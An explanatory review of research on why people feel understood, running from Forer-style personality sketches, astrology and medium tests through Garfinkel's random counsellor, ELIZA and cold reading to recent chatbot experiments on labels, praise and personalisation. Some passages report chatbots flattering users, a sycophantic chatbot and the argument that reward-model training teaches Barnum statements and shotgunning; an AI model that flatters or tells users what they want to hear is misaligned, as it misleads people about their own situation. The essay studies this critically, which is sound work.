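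Carlson asked Harrison Gough, who wrote the CPI, to look for any experiment in which people had recognised accurate descriptions of themselves, and Gough found none. They seem to have missed the one by Greene and colleagues, who had used the CPI four years earlier. That experiment and the 80% in Wyman and Vyse's experiment suggest that people know themselves well enough for a test of this kind if the description is easy to read.

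Carlson had also hoped to learn which parts of a description people recognised, so volunteers ranked the three texts separately on their sections about personality, relationships, education, career and current situation. But in the first responses, volunteers ranked nearly every section of their favourite text first. Carlson suspected that they were not judging the sections independently and discarded the section rankings. Forer had recommended judging each statement separately, but this is of little use if the reader's opinion of the whole text decides every judgement. Mixing up statements from different descriptions before people rate them should reduce this problem.

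At least one set of experiments contradicts Carlson's result. *Self Selection of Astrologically Derived Personality* reports that people chose their own astrological profile more often than chance across 15 valid trials (p below 0.001). Adding nine trials that had not met the conditions for inclusion weakened the evidence (p below 0.01). The experiments also differed in whether people knew that the profiles came from astrology. Those who knew could have looked for the traits of their star sign, a clue that Carlson's comparison group controlled for. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the profiles contained real insight.

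### Readings by mediums

Mediums make many claims that people can check more easily than claims about their personality. For example, someone probably knows whether they had an uncle with a limp, but may not know whether they are unusually dominant.

O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005), in *Testing alleged mediumship*, tested five professional mediums under conditions that ruled out cold reading. Each medium gave one reading for each of the same five men, called sitters, for a total of 25 readings. The medium and the sitter were in separate soundproofed rooms and never met. The sitters later rated the statements from all 25 readings (1,165 statements, according to O'Keeffe's thesis) on a seven-point scale for how well they applied, without knowing which were meant for them.

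A medium can accidentally reveal which sitter a reading is for. If she mentions that she has just had a big lunch, a sitter who came in the afternoon may guess that the reading is his. The experimenters therefore changed the order of the sitters from day to day. The person who looked after the medium never learned which sitter was in the other room, and exchanged only coded text messages with the colleague who knew.

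O'Keeffe also kept related claims together as one statement when dividing up a reading. Suppose a medium describes an uncle who has a tattoo, a moustache and a limp. If sitters rated "you have an uncle", "you have an uncle with a tattoo" and so on separately, anyone with a dead uncle would credit the medium several times.

Some sitters gave higher ratings than others, and some readings were longer or more widely acceptable. To allow for this, O'Keeffe compared the true pairing of each medium's five readings and the five sitters with all 120 possible pairings. For each pairing, he added up the scores that the sitters gave to the readings assigned to them. Every pairing includes each sitter and each reading once, so a generous sitter or a popular reading raises all 120 totals equally. If the mediums knew something about individual sitters, the true pairing should have had one of the highest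 totals. When O'Keeffe combined the five mediums, about 70% of the pairings scored at least as high as the true one. Even for the most successful mediums, 27% did.

The mediums did even worse by a simpler measure. The intended sitter gave the highest score to only one of the 25 readings, when five would be expected by chance. Jarrett (2005), in *Testing mediums*, adds that some statements got high ratings from everyone, whoever they were meant for, and that these tended to be general, such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?" If each sitter had rated only his own readings, those statements would have counted in the mediums' favour.

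### Asking experts instead

Researchers can ask someone else to match the descriptions to the people, so that the result doesn't depend on how well people recognise themselves. In the second part of Carlson's experiment, astrologers received a natal chart and three CPI profiles, one of which belonged to the same person as the chart. They chose correctly in 40 of 116 cases (34%), compared with the 33% expected by chance and the 50% or more they had predicted. They were no more likely to be right when they rated the match highly.

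*Support for astrology from Carlson experiment* accuses Carlson of a skewed design and of ignoring his own criteria, and argues that a proper analysis of the astrologers' rankings and ratings favours astrology (p values of 0.054 and 0.037). The astrologers did put the correct profile last less often than chance would predict (28 times out of 114, rather than 38). But Carlson had decided beforehand to disregard any result less than 2.5 standard deviations from chance, and this one was 2.0. The effect sizes in the reanalysis, 0.15 and 0.10, are also small, and far below what the astrologers had predicted.

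Later tests gave astrologers more information about each person. McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, asked six expert astrologers to match 23 birth charts to 23 case files containing life histories, photographs and the results of two psychological tests. Random matching would get one match right on average. The astrologers did no better than chance or a person with no training in astrology.

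Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, ran a much larger test for the website Clearer Thinking. They asked astrologers what they would need to know about a person to guess their chart, then put those questions to 12 volunteers. For each volunteer, 152 astrologers read the answers and chose one of five charts. They got an average of 2.49 of the 12 right (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.7), compared with 2.4 expected by chance. Nobody got more than five right. Any two astrologers with similar experience chose the same chart only 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 20% for random choices.

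The astrologers had little idea how badly they were doing. Right after the test, those with a little experience thought they had got 5.0 right on average. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought they had averaged 10.2, but their true average was 2.2. People who make such judgements for a living can evidently feel sure of them and still be wrong, as Hyman was when he read palms.

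Greenberg and Ferretti found a more favourable result when, at someone's request, they looked separately at the 17 astrologers they could confirm were professionals. This group averaged 3.29 right (p = 0.003). They advise caution because they chose the group only after seeing the data, and because the six with the strongest credentials averaged only 2.83. All 17 also judged the same 12 volunteers, so if a few of the correct charts happened to look attractive for some irrelevant reason, many of the astrologers would have benefited. A new test with more volunteers would settle whether the result holds.

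### Choosing the decoys

A decoy should differ from the true description in what is being tested, but not in anything else that could give the answer away. A natal chart reveals the year of birth, so an astrologer could rule out charts from the wrong generation by estimating the volunteer's age. Greenberg and Ferretti therefore used the volunteer's own birth year for all five charts. They also made sure no two charts had the same sun sign or moon sign, so that an astrologer with real skill would have a basis for telling the charts apart.

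O'Keeffe tested a psychic who claimed to learn about people from their belongings. Four men and a woman each carried an identical ring for a month, and the psychic gave a reading for each ring. The five people then ranked all the readings by how well they applied, and nobody ranked their own first. One reading, about 290 words long, referred to a "lady". Four of the five people ranked it last, and O'Keeffe thinks that one word was the reason. The reading was meant for one of the men, so the word counted against the psychic. If it had been meant for the woman, she might have picked it out because of the same word, and the psychic would have scored a hit just by guessing her sex.

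Decoys from similar people make it harder for participants to pick out their own description. Neuroskeptic suggests that some students in Wyman and Vyse's experiment may have failed because the other summary came from someone much like them, which is likely at a small college. In a more varied group, more people would probably recognise their own summary, but partly from features they shared with many others, such as being young. Similar decoys prevent this, so a lower hit rate against them can be better evidence that a description captures something individual than a higher rate against varied ones.

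Chatbot replies contain stronger clues about who they were written for than any of these texts. If the woman in the accounts office had to pick between her own reply and one for a man going through a divorce, she could tell from the topic. Even if the other reply were for someone who also hated their job, she would recognize hers by the four years and the stolen report. She could pick correctly every time without considering whether the chatbot was right about Priya.

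## Conversations with a partner that understands nothing

Forer's students could only accept or reject the text in front of them. People in a conversation can do much more to make their partner's words fit, so they may feel understood even if the partner has understood nothing. They supply details for the partner to use, and their reactions show which guesses were right. If an answer makes no sense, they can ask again or decide that they put the question badly.

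### A counsellor who answered at random

In the 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel tested how people make sense of answers that have nothing to do with their questions. He described the experiment in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, a 1959 conference paper that appeared in full only in 2019. Ten undergraduates thought they were helping a psychiatry department explore new ways of giving advice. Each described a serious personal problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded their thoughts on tape. The answers, half yes and half no, came from a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same sequence of answers.

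None of the students had trouble getting through the session, and all of them talked about the "advice" they had received. They often credited the counsellor with ideas from their own questions. One asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study. When the answer was no, he remarked that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study.

Another student was Jewish and was dating a gentile girl, which he thought his father disliked. He asked whether he should go on seeing her, and the answer was no. He said that an outsider could perhaps see things he couldn't. Two questions later he asked whether he should still date her if his father gave permission without meaning it. The answer was yes, which surprised him, and he suggested that the counsellor didn't know what his father was like.

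In his ninth question, he asked whether he and the girl, if they married and chose a new religion, should tell their children about their old religious difference or let them believe that the parents had always held the new one. The answer was "no," and he agreed because the children would find out anyway and feel that their parents had hidden something. He had taken the "no" as rejecting the second option, but if he had applied it to the first, he would have received the opposite advice.

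When answers contradicted each other, students decided that the counsellor had since learned more, had changed his mind or didn't know enough about the problem. Some blamed their own wording, or waited for later answers to explain the earlier ones. A physics student with poor grades heard that he could improve his study habits and get his degree and, a few questions later, that he could do neither. He concluded that he should quit, and added that he had felt all along that he didn't need a degree for the work he wanted to do, which was inventing.

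More students suspected a trick than tested for one. Their suspicions faded when the answers made good sense, and were most likely to fade when the answers matched what they already thought. Afterwards, they were all surprised by how much of the advice they had contributed themselves.

Hyman later wrote that the typical student was sure the counsellor fully understood the problem. Garfinkel's own report is more cautious. The student with the gentile girlfriend said the answers were perhaps what he would have expected from someone who fully understood, but he also said repeatedly that the counsellor didn't know the people involved. Garfinkel did not ask for ratings and, like Forer, gave nobody genuine feedback for comparison. So the experiment shows that people can turn random answers into advice, but it didn't measure how well understood they felt.

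Peter McHugh ran a similar experiment, published in 1968, with a "psychiatrist" in place of the student counsellor. McHugh had probably read out Garfinkel's random answers too, since the student with the gentile girlfriend called his counsellor "Mr. McHugh". According to Brody (1975), in *The Relationship Among Status Characteristics, Performance Expectations, Procedural Expectations*, McHugh varied the mix of answers from an even split to all the same. He expected people who kept hearing the same answer to realise it had nothing to do with their questions. He also expected trouble when someone repeated a question and got a different answer. The disruption was weaker than he predicted. People doubted their own perceptions or assumed the psychiatrist had his reasons.

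Brody thinks the set-up encouraged this. The experimenters had told students that the adviser would help them, and most of the students had probably never been in therapy, so they had little idea what a bad session would be like. They may also have been reluctant to doubt someone of higher status. Brody's own experiment, with 20 people in each condition, suggests they would have been less forgiving if another first-year student had given the answers. People playing a word game tended to object later and less often to broken rules when their opponent had higher status than they did. An adviser's prestige may matter most when the answers have faults to excuse, just as status mattered only for the unfavourable stock sketches.

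### How ELIZA produced a reply

The random answers did not depend on anything the students said. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, used a little of what people typed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a version that imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, the kind who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. He gives the example of a user who types "You are very helpful":

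1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right for keywords and finds "you". If it finds several keywords, it normally uses the one with the highest rank.
2. During the scan it swaps "you" and "I", which turns the sentence into "I are very helpful".
3. It tries the patterns listed under "you" in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires "I are", so it matches, and ELIZA separates out the words that follow, "very helpful".
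4. It adds those words to the first template for that pattern and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time this pattern matches, it will use the next template, which begins "Does it please you to believe I am".

ELIZA would have handled "very late", or a nonsense word, in exactly the same way.

If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed something like "Please go on" or used an earlier remark that it had stored. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a young woman mentions near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, ELIZA prints a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, and she types "Bullies". Her answer contains no keyword, so the program uses the stored remark and prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. A reader could easily think that the program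 had noticed a similarity between the two men.

ELIZA's script did contain some general knowledge about people. Weizenbaum gave the word "everybody" a high rank because people who use it often have someone specific in mind. Someone who typed "I know everybody laughed at me" might therefore get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". That reply is generic, like half of the reply to the woman in the accounts office, and Weizenbaum wrote it before anyone used the program.

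Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum thought the program's role as a psychiatrist helped create this impression. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Users credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight in the same way, and so kept their sense of being heard.

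This evidence is anecdotal, since Weizenbaum doesn't say how many people used the program or how many it fooled. He suggested an experiment in which researchers would make ELIZA systematically worse to find out when people stopped believing in it. He also thought the right test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, not whether it could keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told.

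### Cold reading

Hyman calls the psychotherapist version of ELIZA a primitive cold reader, because it falls back on stock phrases and repeats people's own words to them. A human cold reader also makes guesses about the client and learns from the reaction.

Cold readers start with likely guesses. They assume that people are more alike than different, that the same stages of life, such as marriage and old age, cause most people's problems, and that a client has probably come about love, money or health. They then narrow their guesses using the client's clothes, hands and way of speaking. Hyman also recommends studying opinion polls, because someone's age, education, home region and parents' religion predict many of their beliefs.

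The reader then fishes for information by phrasing a guess as a question. If the client reacts well, the reader repeats the guess as a fact. A palm reader can find out the client's main concern faster by saying that time is short and asking which line to read first. A client who picks the heart line is probably worried about a relationship, and one who picks the fate line about work or money. Clients tend to forget that they supplied the information. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reader whose client talked for about three-quarters of the session. Afterwards the client insisted she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for telling her so much.

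Hyman thinks such clients make sense of vague or contradictory statements the same way anyone follows ordinary speech, by filling in a good deal from context. He suggests that a reading needs a fairly intelligent client to work well.

The details people fill in can also change what they remember. In an experiment by Hyman and his colleagues, people read a sketch that made a man seem either friendly or miserly, then a second that included the word "charitable". Those who thought he was friendly later picked out "generous", which had not appeared, as often as "charitable", while those who thought he was miserly did not confuse the two words. A client who already likes a fortune-teller may likewise remember a kinder or more definite remark than the one she heard.

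*Cold Reading*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's encyclopedia, says that casual accounts tend to exaggerate how much basic cold reading techniques can achieve. Hyman's stories are mostly about readings that worked, so they don't show how often cold readers fail.

### Are chatbots mechanical psychics?

The software engineer Baldur Bjarnason argued in *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023) that chatbots seem intelligent for the same reasons that psychics seem psychic. In his step-by-step comparison, both have a self-selected audience that is primed before the performance begins. A psychic then has to work out what sort of person the client is, whereas a chatbot gets its context from the user's prompt. Users test the chatbot themselves, and each answer that seems to fit makes the next one more convincing. Bjarnason writes elsewhere that every reply is "just a statistically plausible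 guess" and that subjective validation makes it look coherent.

Bjarnason also suspects that training makes this worse. Developers often train a chatbot with a second model that predicts which replies people will rate highly. Bjarnason argues that this model can't check facts, so it rewards the tone and structure of statements people have rated as accurate. The chatbot would then learn the psychic's methods, including Barnum statements and "shotgunning" (making many guesses so that some are right). Bjarnason offers this as an opinion, without an experiment to test it.

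The essay mainly argued against the belief that chatbots are intelligent at all. Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, welcomed the essay as an explanation of why people take language models so seriously. But subjective validation can't make a faulty program run or an invalid proof pass a computer check, so it can't explain what language models now achieve in programming and mathematics. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post about the essay, also objects to how Bjarnason argues, including the use of a title that makes readers sceptical before they begin.

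The comparison is more plausible as an explanation of why people feel understood. But a statistically plausible guess can still be a real insight. The character reader who worked out that his client was a widow was also guessing, and he was right because he based his guess on her ring, dress and shoes. The question is therefore how much a reply depends on the particular person.

Language models differ greatly from both Garfinkel's counsellor and ELIZA on this point. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains that a language model usually generates each word from the whole of the previous conversation, including its own replies. Weizenbaum hoped that if a man said he was not married and later mentioned his wife, a future ELIZA would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. The 1966 ELIZA could not do this because it kept no record of facts about him. A language model receives both remarks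 as input and can easily make the inference.

If the woman in the accounts office had written that she began to dread Mondays when a new manager arrived, rather than when Priya left, a language model could have suggested a different cause. ELIZA would only have copied different words into its templates, and the random answers would have stayed the same.

But a model that receives all this information may still make little use of it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Independent raters found the models' replies more empathic, with average scores of 4.14 to 4.20 compared with 3.71 for the human replies, but the models' replies tended to follow a template.

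A long conversation also gives a chatbot more of what a cold reader needs, which is details to repeat and clues about what is probably true of someone in the user's position. So the information that makes real insight possible can also make the illusion more convincing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues both that ChatGPT encourages people to credit it with more complicated abilities than it has, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect, and that it is not a simple system like ELIZA.

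The wording of a reply may not reveal whether the user has been understood. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) points out that a psychiatrist and ELIZA might respond to a patient in the same words. ELIZA and Garfinkel's random counsellor show that people can feel understood when nobody has understood them, but they don't show that this happens every time someone feels understood. Even if the counsellor had listened carefully and given the best yes-or-no answer to every question, the students would still have had to work out what he meant.

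## Experiments that change the label or the praise but not the knowledge

Researchers can keep a writer's knowledge of the reader constant and change something else, such as who the reader thinks wrote the text or how flattering it is. If ratings then change, better understanding of the reader can't be the reason. Snyder and Larson's 1972 experiment with the "for you" label worked this way, and several recent experiments with AI are similar.

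### Good and bad news for investors

Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, asked 238 adults for their date, time and place of birth, gave them a short personality test and had them play an investment game. The players divided $10,000 of virtual money between high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. They then read three predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had prepared in advance without using anything they had learned about the players. The players were told that one prediction came from astrology, one from their personality and one from an AI model's analysis of their behaviour.

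Half of the players read from all three sources that they would make rational decisions, had a good grasp of their emotions and would see their portfolio do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive, let emotions sway their decisions and would see their portfolio do worse than average. The AI prediction opened with a remark about "the digital echo of your actions" and the astrological one with the Moon and Saturn, but the assessments that followed had the same wording.

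Eunhae Lee's thesis on the experiment, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Good news | Bad news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation for validity and nine-tenths for personalisation. Good news made people much more willing to believe that a prediction was tailored to them, although neither version was tailored.

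The favourable predictions may also have been true more often, as with the favourable Barnum sketches. The players had just made ten rounds of decisions, so anyone who had invested calmly had grounds for rejecting a prediction that called them impulsive. Lee and colleagues had no separate ratings of how widely each prediction applied, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery.

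The supposed source of a prediction affected ratings less than whether it was good or bad news. On average, people rated the astrological prediction 0.66 points less valid than the AI one, about half the effect of bad news. They rated the personality and AI predictions about the same. Bad news lowered the ratings by a similar amount for all three sources.

People who believed one prediction tended to believe the others. Lee and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of a prediction across the four qualities. People who rated the astrological prediction one point higher rated the AI prediction 0.31 points higher on average, after adjusting for their rating of the personality prediction and other characteristics. The corresponding figure for the personality prediction was 0.46. But each person got the same verdict three times, so someone who agreed with it had a reason to accept all three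 predictions, whatever they thought of astrology. A separate questionnaire provides better evidence of a link with superstition. People who scored one standard deviation higher in paranormal beliefs rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid.

Lee and colleagues' measure of analytical thinking gives little support to their conclusion that belief in AI predictions depends more on intuition than on critical evaluation. If anything, more analytical people found the AI prediction more valid, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interest in the topic was more clearly associated with perceived validity. Each extra point on a five-point scale of interest in one's own future investing was associated with a validity rating 0.27 points higher. People who take a personal problem to a chatbot are presumably very interested in what it tells them.

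### Material that only looks personal

*Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* explains that digital health researchers use "personalisation" both for telling readers that information is especially for them and for choosing information to suit them. An example of the second is giving reasons to eat fruit only to people who say they don't eat any. In placebo tailoring, the material looks individual but everyone gets the same advice.

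Webb's *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (2005) followed up an experiment with 240 adult smokers. In that first experiment, smokers received a standard booklet, a slightly personalised one or a heavily personalised one, all with the same content about smoking. They rated the booklet more highly the more personal it looked. Readiness to quit and confidence that they could quit showed only weaker trends in the same direction, and the effect on readiness depended on what people expected of tailored material.

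In the follow-up, Webb randomly assigned 205 smokers to a standard or a personalised-looking booklet. Some first got a letter that raised their expectations of the booklet. Smokers with the personalised-looking booklet rated it more highly, were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting. The letter also improved ratings and readiness, but Webb reports no effect on progress. According to *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, the letter also did not make smokers more confident that they could quit.

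Believing that a treatment is personalised can even reduce pain. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) applied painful heat to the forearms of 85 healthy young adults, who used a sham pain-relief machine. Everyone first took a sham genetic test and a sham skin test. One group watched the experimenter adjust the machine's dials to their results, while the other heard that the tests only checked their eligibility. Switching on the machine reduced pain intensity by 11% in the first group and 3% in the second, and unpleasantness by 16% and 3%. The assistant who collected these ratings did not know which group anyone was in.

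Telling people that something was personalised for them doesn't always change how they respond to it. Sandra (2021), in *Placebo Effects in Precision Medicine*, studied 54 young adults with mild symptoms of depression and told some of them that an algorithm had chosen exercise as the best treatment for them. They did not expect more from exercise than the others did, and both groups improved at similar rates. Sandra suggests that the instructions may have been too weak to change expectations, or that exercise may have helped everyone so much that it left little room for further benefit.

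These results also limit what we can infer from a reply's benefits. If the woman in the accounts office feels calmer after reading her reply, or finally confronts her manager, the reply has helped her, but it might have helped just as much if the chatbot had been wrong about Priya.

### Who people think is listening

In experiments on empathy, the important label is usually whether a reply came from a person or an AI. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe an emotionally difficult situation and gave them a reply from either a human or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. They varied the reply's true source separately from its label. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that these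 effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

Better understanding can't explain the effect of the label, but it might explain the effect of the true source, because Yin and colleagues also found that the AI was better at detecting emotions. Changing the real writer also changes the text, so we can't tell from such an experiment whether readers are responding to insight or to style.

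*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which every participant got an AI-written reply with a randomly assigned author label, so differences between human and AI writing could not affect the ratings. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author. Those who saw the human label gave lower ratings the more they suspected that the supposed author had used AI to edit the reply.

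The label's effect seems to be fairly small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), people rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic and 0.28 more reliable when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI. They didn't rate it easier to understand. Each group had about 350 people. Advice supposedly written by a human with AI was rated no higher than advice supposedly written by AI alone.

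Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found less consistent effects for advice about relationships. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice with a human label, an AI label or no label, and the label had no significant effect. The 641 exclude 288 people who couldn't remember their instructions, including the label. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page, and the human label raised ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21.

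Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to those of the person seeking advice. Anyone who doubts that a language model has emotions should give a lower rating after learning that it wrote the text, so a lower rating does not necessarily show bias. The label had no significant effect on cognitive empathy, measured by asking whether the author seemed to detect the person's emotional state. That question is closer to what people mean when they say that a chatbot understood them.

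The wording of the advice had a much larger effect. In the second experiment, advice from GPT-4 scored 4.17 out of 5 for detecting the person's emotional state, compared with 3.50 for advice from humans, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. Both the humans and GPT-4 wrote to an imaginary friend facing a break-up, and they knew only how long the relationship had lasted, whether the couple was heterosexual or homosexual, and whether the problem was cheating or a move abroad. Since neither knew more than the other, the difference must have come from how they wrote.

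This may not apply to ordinary chatbot use, for two reasons. The raters were judging advice meant for someone else, so they couldn't compare it with their own feelings. The advice was also not typical of what chatbots write, because GPT-4 was told to sound human and Festor and colleagues chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human.

The difference can be large when people judge how a reply makes them feel. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which concerns support for people facing verbal harassment, people felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43 on average) than after replies from human experts (4.15), a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. Human non-experts did no worse than the experts, at 4.39. The models' advantage over the experts was larger for how able people felt to cope (1.15 standard deviations). An encouraging reply can help someone cope without containing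 any particular insight.

Students seem to react similarly to feedback on their own work. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) gave trainee teachers in Germany unlabelled comments on their analysis of a poem, either from their teacher or from a language model that imitated the teacher's earlier comments. The students perceived the two much alike, except where the model repeated itself, and couldn't tell which they had received. Many objected to the comments when asked to suppose that they were automatic. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 32 students and they only imagined the change of author, but it fits the other results.

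An AI label can also raise ratings, depending on what people believe about AI. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment in which people who were led to believe that an AI had caring motives found it more trustworthy and empathetic than others did, and thought it performed better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the AI label also led to higher ratings than the astrology label. Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, so if the label lowers their ratings, a high score for understanding already includes that reduction.

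### Expectations and performance

In some tasks, researchers can check whether a system has improved or people only think it has. Kosch and colleagues told people that an AI was adapting to them, either by responding to their errors or by reading signals from their bodies. These people expected to perform better before the task and rated their performance more highly afterward, although it had not improved.

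von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried something similar with a computer mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with what they thought were an ordinary mouse, a mouse with predictive AI and a mouse whose AI read their pulse and sweat through a sensor under the other hand. It was the same mouse each time. The students expected to do better with the two AI versions, but they were no faster or more accurate. Nor did they find the mouse easier to use or the task less demanding. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

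The raised expectations carried over into later ratings in one experiment but not in the one with the mouse, perhaps because people can tell more easily how well they are doing with a mouse. Each student made 675 clicks and could see whether each one hit the target. If so, expectations should influence ratings of a chatbot's insight more, because the reader of a reply rarely gets such clear feedback. The woman in the accounts office would have to think hard about Priya, and might still not be sure.

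Expectations can sometimes improve performance too. Von Felten and colleagues point out that some other AI placebo studies found faster reactions. So although Kosch and colleagues' experiment shows that ratings can rise when performance doesn't, we shouldn't assume that higher ratings are always illusory. Von Felten and colleagues also mention a study by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they followed its advice.

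### Praise and agreement

Chatbots can flatter people without predicting that they will do well. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* cites research in which consumers were more willing to accept an AI's product recommendations when it made ingratiating comments. The researchers thought people might see these comments as more accurate and objective. If so, praise can make its source seem better informed, as well as putting people in a good mood.

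Agreement is harder to study than praise, because a chatbot can't agree with someone without using what they have said. In the 2026 experiment, the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to feel best understood by it, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. They may also have preferred it because they felt understood, rather than the other way round.

In a better test, researchers would write two replies to the same message, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and include the same details from the message in both. They would then show each user one of the replies at random. If users rated the agreeing reply higher for understanding, the reason couldn't be that its author knew more about them.

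Even this would not prove that users were mistaking agreement for insight. Suppose the chatbot disagrees with the woman and suggests that her manager probably didn't mean to take credit for her report. After four years in the office, she may know that he did. She would then be right to rate the reply lower, because the chatbot had misunderstood the situation. To rule this out, the researchers would need cases where they knew who was right, or disagreements about something other than the facts of the user's life.

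### Why a difference in ratings is not a share

We could use these experiments to divide up an ordinary rating only if praise added the same amount to every reply. Good news adds 1.48 points to perceived personalisation when there is no knowledge at all. If it always added that much, perhaps about a point and a half of the woman's six out of seven would come from praise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply with neither praise nor knowledge is rated 3.7 for insight. Praise alone raises the rating to 5.2, knowledge alone to 5.8, and both together to 6.0. Praise then adds 1.5 points without knowledge but only 0.2 with it, and knowledge adds 2.1 points without praise but only 0.8 with it. The share due to each depends on which we add first, and an experiment that varies praise only in replies without knowledge would measure just the 1.5.

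The experiments with labels and praise show that ratings of understanding can rise or fall, sometimes by most of a standard deviation, while the writer's knowledge stays the same. To find out how much of a typical chatbot user's rating arises this way, researchers also have to vary what information the model has about the user.

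## Randomised trials that change what the model knows about the user

Researchers can test whether users respond to what a chatbot knows about them by giving it background information about some users, chosen at random, and withholding it for others. Researchers ran several such trials in 2025 and 2026, in which participants rated their own conversations.

The two versions of the chatbot differ less than it sounds, because even the one without background information can read whatever the user types. Forer's sketch, by comparison, contained nothing about any of his students. If the woman in the accounts office took part, both versions would have her account of the stolen report and of Priya, but only one would also have her age, her hobbies or what she said last week. These trials therefore measure how much background information adds to a conversation, and don't show how a conversation compares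 with a stock text like Forer's.

### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as boundaries with someone who drained them or a difficult conversation they needed to have. They had first filled in a long survey about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events. The chatbot received a summary of these answers in the survey group, a summary of the previous days' conversations in the memory group, and neither in the control group.

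The two personalised chatbots were instructed to give very few "generic and universally applicable" replies, and to use personal details without announcing that they had them. For example, if someone who liked spicy food asked for a date idea, the chatbot should suggest a particular dish at a new Thai restaurant, not just dinner out. The control chatbot was also instructed to give specific replies that built on the user's points, so it was not generic in the Barnum sense either.

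After the fifth day, users rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that the replies felt personalised to them, that the chatbot seemed to have information about their preferences, that its responses were generic, and that it seemed to know them well. Compared with the control group, the combined personalisation score was 0.80 points higher in the memory group (d = 0.67, about two-thirds of a standard deviation) and 0.94 points higher in the survey group (d = 0.79).

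So users did notice, but they didn't feel closer to the personalised chatbots. Each day they chose one of seven pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt, and the averages were 4.22 in the survey group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group. With groups this large, a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose over the five days at similar rates in all three groups. Ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed level and did not differ between groups.

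On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points out of seven with memory and 0.39 with the survey. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so it differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions, which Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge may explain the result. They also suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them so soon, but this can't explain the gap in the memory group. Because the gap was almost as large without personal information as with it, the survey answers may have contributed little. The survey group partly caught up over the following days.

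The same problem affects the main finding. Some of the 0.80 and 0.94 points may come from instructions to avoid generic replies rather than from the information about the user. A fourth group, whose chatbot had the survey group's instructions but a stranger's survey answers, would have helped separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how far users felt understood. A user might agree that the chatbot had information about her preferences because it mentioned that she was vegetarian, without thinking it understood anything about her marriage. The statement that it "seemed to know me well" is closer to perceived insight, but Akbulut and colleagues report only the combined score. Still, this is some of the best evidence that users aren't simply reading themselves into whatever they get, because if they were, the three groups should have given the same answers.

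The number of personal disclosures to the chatbot also rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although people did not describe their conversations as more intimate. A chatbot with memory may therefore have more details to repeat.

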